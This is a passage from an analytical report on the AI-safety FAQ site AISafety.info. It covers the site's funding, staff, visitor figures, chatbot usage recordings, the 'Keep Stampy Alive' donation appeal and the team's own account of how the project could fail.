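Ten fellows across the two rounds would have cost $75,000 of the roughly $101,000 that SHfHS and LTFF gave for fellowships. The remaining $26,000 could have paid for three more. Lightspeed's $75,000 offer for another fellowship would pay for exactly ten places. In October 2023 the team promised news of a third round, but it's unclear whether it took place.

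The site paid its writers the equivalent of $30,000 a year, less than half of Miles's stipend from LTFF.

### Who does the work

The team's 2023 request on Manifund describes four people's roles. Miles was to be quality control manager. Steven Kaas led the fellows and developed ways to keep the answers accurate and engaging. plex, an experienced community manager, had held the project together for two and a half years. Chris Canal, with a background in software management and machine learning, was ready to lead the developers and redesign the site around user research. Canal's role depended most on new funding because the developers were still volunteers.

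Miles's role later became mostly advisory. The site and the YouTube channel are largely separate projects, though the site's writers have helped Miles with scripts. So SFF's grants to AISafety.info probably didn't pay for the channel as a whole, but some of the money could have gone to staff time on videos.

It's harder to say who runs the site in 2026. The March 2026 home page, preserved by Longterm Wiki, credits "a global team of specialists and volunteers" and names only Miles, as founder. An undated draft of the site's "about" page mentions a plan for a separate article on who writes and funds the site. Someone who goes by Algon has replied on the EA Forum, on behalf of AISafety.info, to criticism of the site's articles. AED is still a partner project. Most likely, a few writers run the site with some help from AED, but the home page should identify who is in charge, especially since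 it asks readers for donations.

### Answers and visitors

The site had 280 live answers at its soft launch in October 2023 and has only a little over 300 now, but the team kept working. In May 2025 it presented two new introductions, a 16-minute article and a set of 14 short ones. Alignment Research Feed, which collects new writing on AI safety, lists an AISafety.info answer from 26 February 2026 about representation theorems, which concern when a utility function can describe an agent's preferences. A better introduction is probably worth more to most newcomers than another fifty answers like that one.

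The $101,000 in fellowship money works out to about $360 for each of the 280 answers. The real cost of a new answer could be higher, because volunteers had written some of the 280 before the first fellowship, or lower, because the fellows also improved old answers and worked on hundreds of unpublished drafts.

In mid-2023 the team reported about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the site's several web addresses, and considered this low. Around the soft launch, Kaas reported 15,000 in the previous 30 days. Kaas may have counted fewer addresses, so the lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that traffic fell.

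Kaas gave the figure in reply to a comment by Rachel Weinberg on the Manifund request. Weinberg wanted to know how many people visited the site, how long they stayed, what kinds of people they were and how the site helped them. She also asked whether it was useful to a different group from the audience of Miles's channel or was just another entry point.

Kaas answered the first question but warned that the number was a poor guide to the longer term, because the team had been improving the content and hadn't promoted the site much. On the others, Kaas linked to articles about the project's goals and didn't know enough about Miles's strategy to compare the two. Kaas thought a website might have some advantages, such as covering more topics, linking to the best resources and serving people who prefer text to video. These guesses are reasonable, but they don't answer Weinberg's question about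 who the site actually helped.

A count of unique visitors can't show how many people the site reached. It's roughly the number of browsers that opened a page, so a person with a phone and a laptop can count twice. Someone who reads for an hour counts the same as someone who leaves after five seconds. Adding up twelve monthly counts would also overstate the year's audience, because regular readers would be counted again each month. The biggest problem is that the count doesn't distinguish AI safety researchers looking up a definition from people new to the subject, and the case for an introductory site depends mostly on the newcomers.

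Five fellows cost $12,500 a month, or about 83 cents for each of Kaas's 15,000 visitors. If one visitor in a hundred came away with a much better understanding of AI risk, the cost was about $83 per person, which seems cheap. If only one in ten thousand did, the cost was more than $8,000 per person.

The count also leaves out people who read the material elsewhere. Kaas mentioned collaborations with the website AISafety.com, the Campaign for AI Safety and two other partners. The team also planned a tool that would let other websites embed its search function. The number of readers these partnerships brought is unknown.

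### What chatbot users did

The best evidence about individual visitors is *Stampy chatbot usage recordings*, one person's notes on the available screen recordings of people using the chatbot from early June to early August 2024. Much of the early use was by developers running tests, and many other visits were very short. Some people clicked a suggested question and seemed to read the answer. Fewer asked a second question, and those who did almost always picked another suggestion. The reviewer thought this showed "a very casual level of interest".

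The chatbot received a few sincere questions from outsiders. Someone in São Paulo asked why a superintelligent AI wouldn't just change its own objective, and a game programmer in Cape Town wanted advice about moving into AI safety. A few people used the chatbot in other languages, including Spanish and Chinese. The reviewer was satisfied with the answers to the outsiders' questions, but also found technical failures. For example, one user who asked whether AI would kill everyone got an error message.

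The recordings cover only two months, the reviewer didn't count the users in each group, and the team has changed the chatbot since. Still, they suggest that the site helped far fewer people in a typical month than visited it. They can't show how valuable that help was. If the game programmer went on to do useful safety research, that one conversation could matter more than thousands of short visits.

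### The planned launch through Miles's channel

AISafety.info had planned a full launch in 2023, but in May 2025, nineteen months after the soft launch, the team was still preparing to send Miles's viewers to the site. In its *Community Feedback Request*, the team asked readers to criticise the new introductions before Miles released a video linking to them. It expected the introductions to get between a few thousand and tens of thousands of views. In a separate post, the team asked for comments on the script of a 12-minute overview video for the home page, which Miles would also present.

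The top of that range may have been optimistic. If one in a hundred viewers of a typical Miles video followed the link, the site would gain 1,000 to 2,000 visitors, far fewer than it had in a month in 2023. About one viewer in ten would have to click to match the 15,000 visitors Kaas reported. A launch through the channel could still have brought in people who had never heard of the site, but most of the benefit would probably have come from the video itself.

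The feedback request also attracted much less interest than the soft launch. LessWrong's *AI Safety Public Materials* lists it with 6 points and the soft launch with 120. One commenter suggested collapsible sections but said they hadn't had time to review the articles. Other readers may have commented on the articles themselves, so the team could have received more help than this thread shows.

### The "Keep Stampy Alive" appeal

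AISafety.info's *Keep Stampy Alive* sought $40,000 on the donation website Every.org, warning that "Stampy is about to die." The team had cut its monthly spending from about $12,000 to $6,000 and was down to a skeleton crew. It was committed to finishing a video with Miles and an improved chatbot that would satisfy the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest organisations working on AI risk.

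The appeal is undated, but it was online by February 2026, when a copy of the project's donation page, *Stampy's AI Safety Info*, showed $375 from five supporters. The unfinished video with Miles suggests that the team wrote the appeal after May 2025, when it announced that he was making one, so the second half of 2025 or the start of 2026 is most likely. SFF's 2025 list, which has no award for the site, is consistent with those dates.

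By May 2026 the total had reached only $395. That is about 1% of the goal, or one day of the team's usual spending.

The team expected $40,000 to last three to four months, which roughly matches a full team's spending of $12,000 a month. The skeleton crew could have lasted almost seven months on the same money, so the appeal was mainly an attempt to get back to full strength. Even a full team was small, since $12,000 is slightly less than the monthly pay of five fellows in 2023.

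SFF's awards would last much longer than anything the appeal raised:

| SFF award | Amount | Months at $12,000 | Months at $6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $60,000 | 5 | 10 |
| 2026, smaller row | $30,000 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 2026, larger row | $132,000 | 11 | 22 |
| 2026, both rows | $162,000 | 13.5 | 27 |
| 2026, both rows and the full match | $188,000 | 15.7 | 31.3 |

These figures leave out the fiscal sponsor's fee and any other income. If both 2026 awards arrive around the end of the year, they could pay for the full team until about February 2028. The matching pledge is much less certain because SFF has a $10,000 quarterly minimum and the appeal raised only $395 over at least three months. Small gifts from readers almost certainly won't reach that minimum, though a few larger donors could.

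It's also unclear how much of the new money will go to the FAQ. With more funding, the team wanted to make short videos, translate articles, run outreach summits and turn the chatbot into an assistant that helps people reason better. Writing more articles came last on the list. Trying new formats makes sense if few people read the articles, but this is a lot for a team that costs $12,000 a month. LTFF's managers worried that AED was a small group taking on too many projects, and the same concern applies here.

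### How the team thought it could fail

In its Manifund request, the team described two ways the project could fail. The first was that it might never get enough traction to justify its cost, for example because the answers never became good enough for a full launch. The team thought it could avoid this because it saw steady progress. Two years later the content had improved, but the launch through Miles's channel still hadn't happened, and a lack of money seems to have been at least as big a problem as quality.

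The second was that the site could persuade people and still do harm, by spreading mistaken views or only half the argument. A reader who learned that AI will be powerful but not that it's hard to align might decide that the right people should build it as fast as possible.

The 2026 home page doesn't guard against this very well. The titles of its four short arguments don't mention that developers don't know how to give an AI the goals they intend. The linked articles may explain this, but the chatbot recordings suggest many visitors don't read that far. A fifth heading about the difficulty of alignment would be an easy improvement.

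The team has taken some precautions against presenting mistaken views. The draft "about" page promises to represent all the major positions where researchers disagree, and Algon removed a claim about self-driving cars after a reader challenged it. By contrast, the team meant its 2025 introductions to be "a frank presentation of our beliefs". This probably makes them clearer and more interesting, but newcomers are less likely to notice if those beliefs are wrong.

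The team tried to find out what outsiders take away from its material. It asked readers to send the overview video's script and a ten-minute survey to friends and family who weren't already worried about AI. In March 2026, the home page also had a short survey for visitors. The team should publish the answers, which could show whether newcomers understand why alignment is hard.
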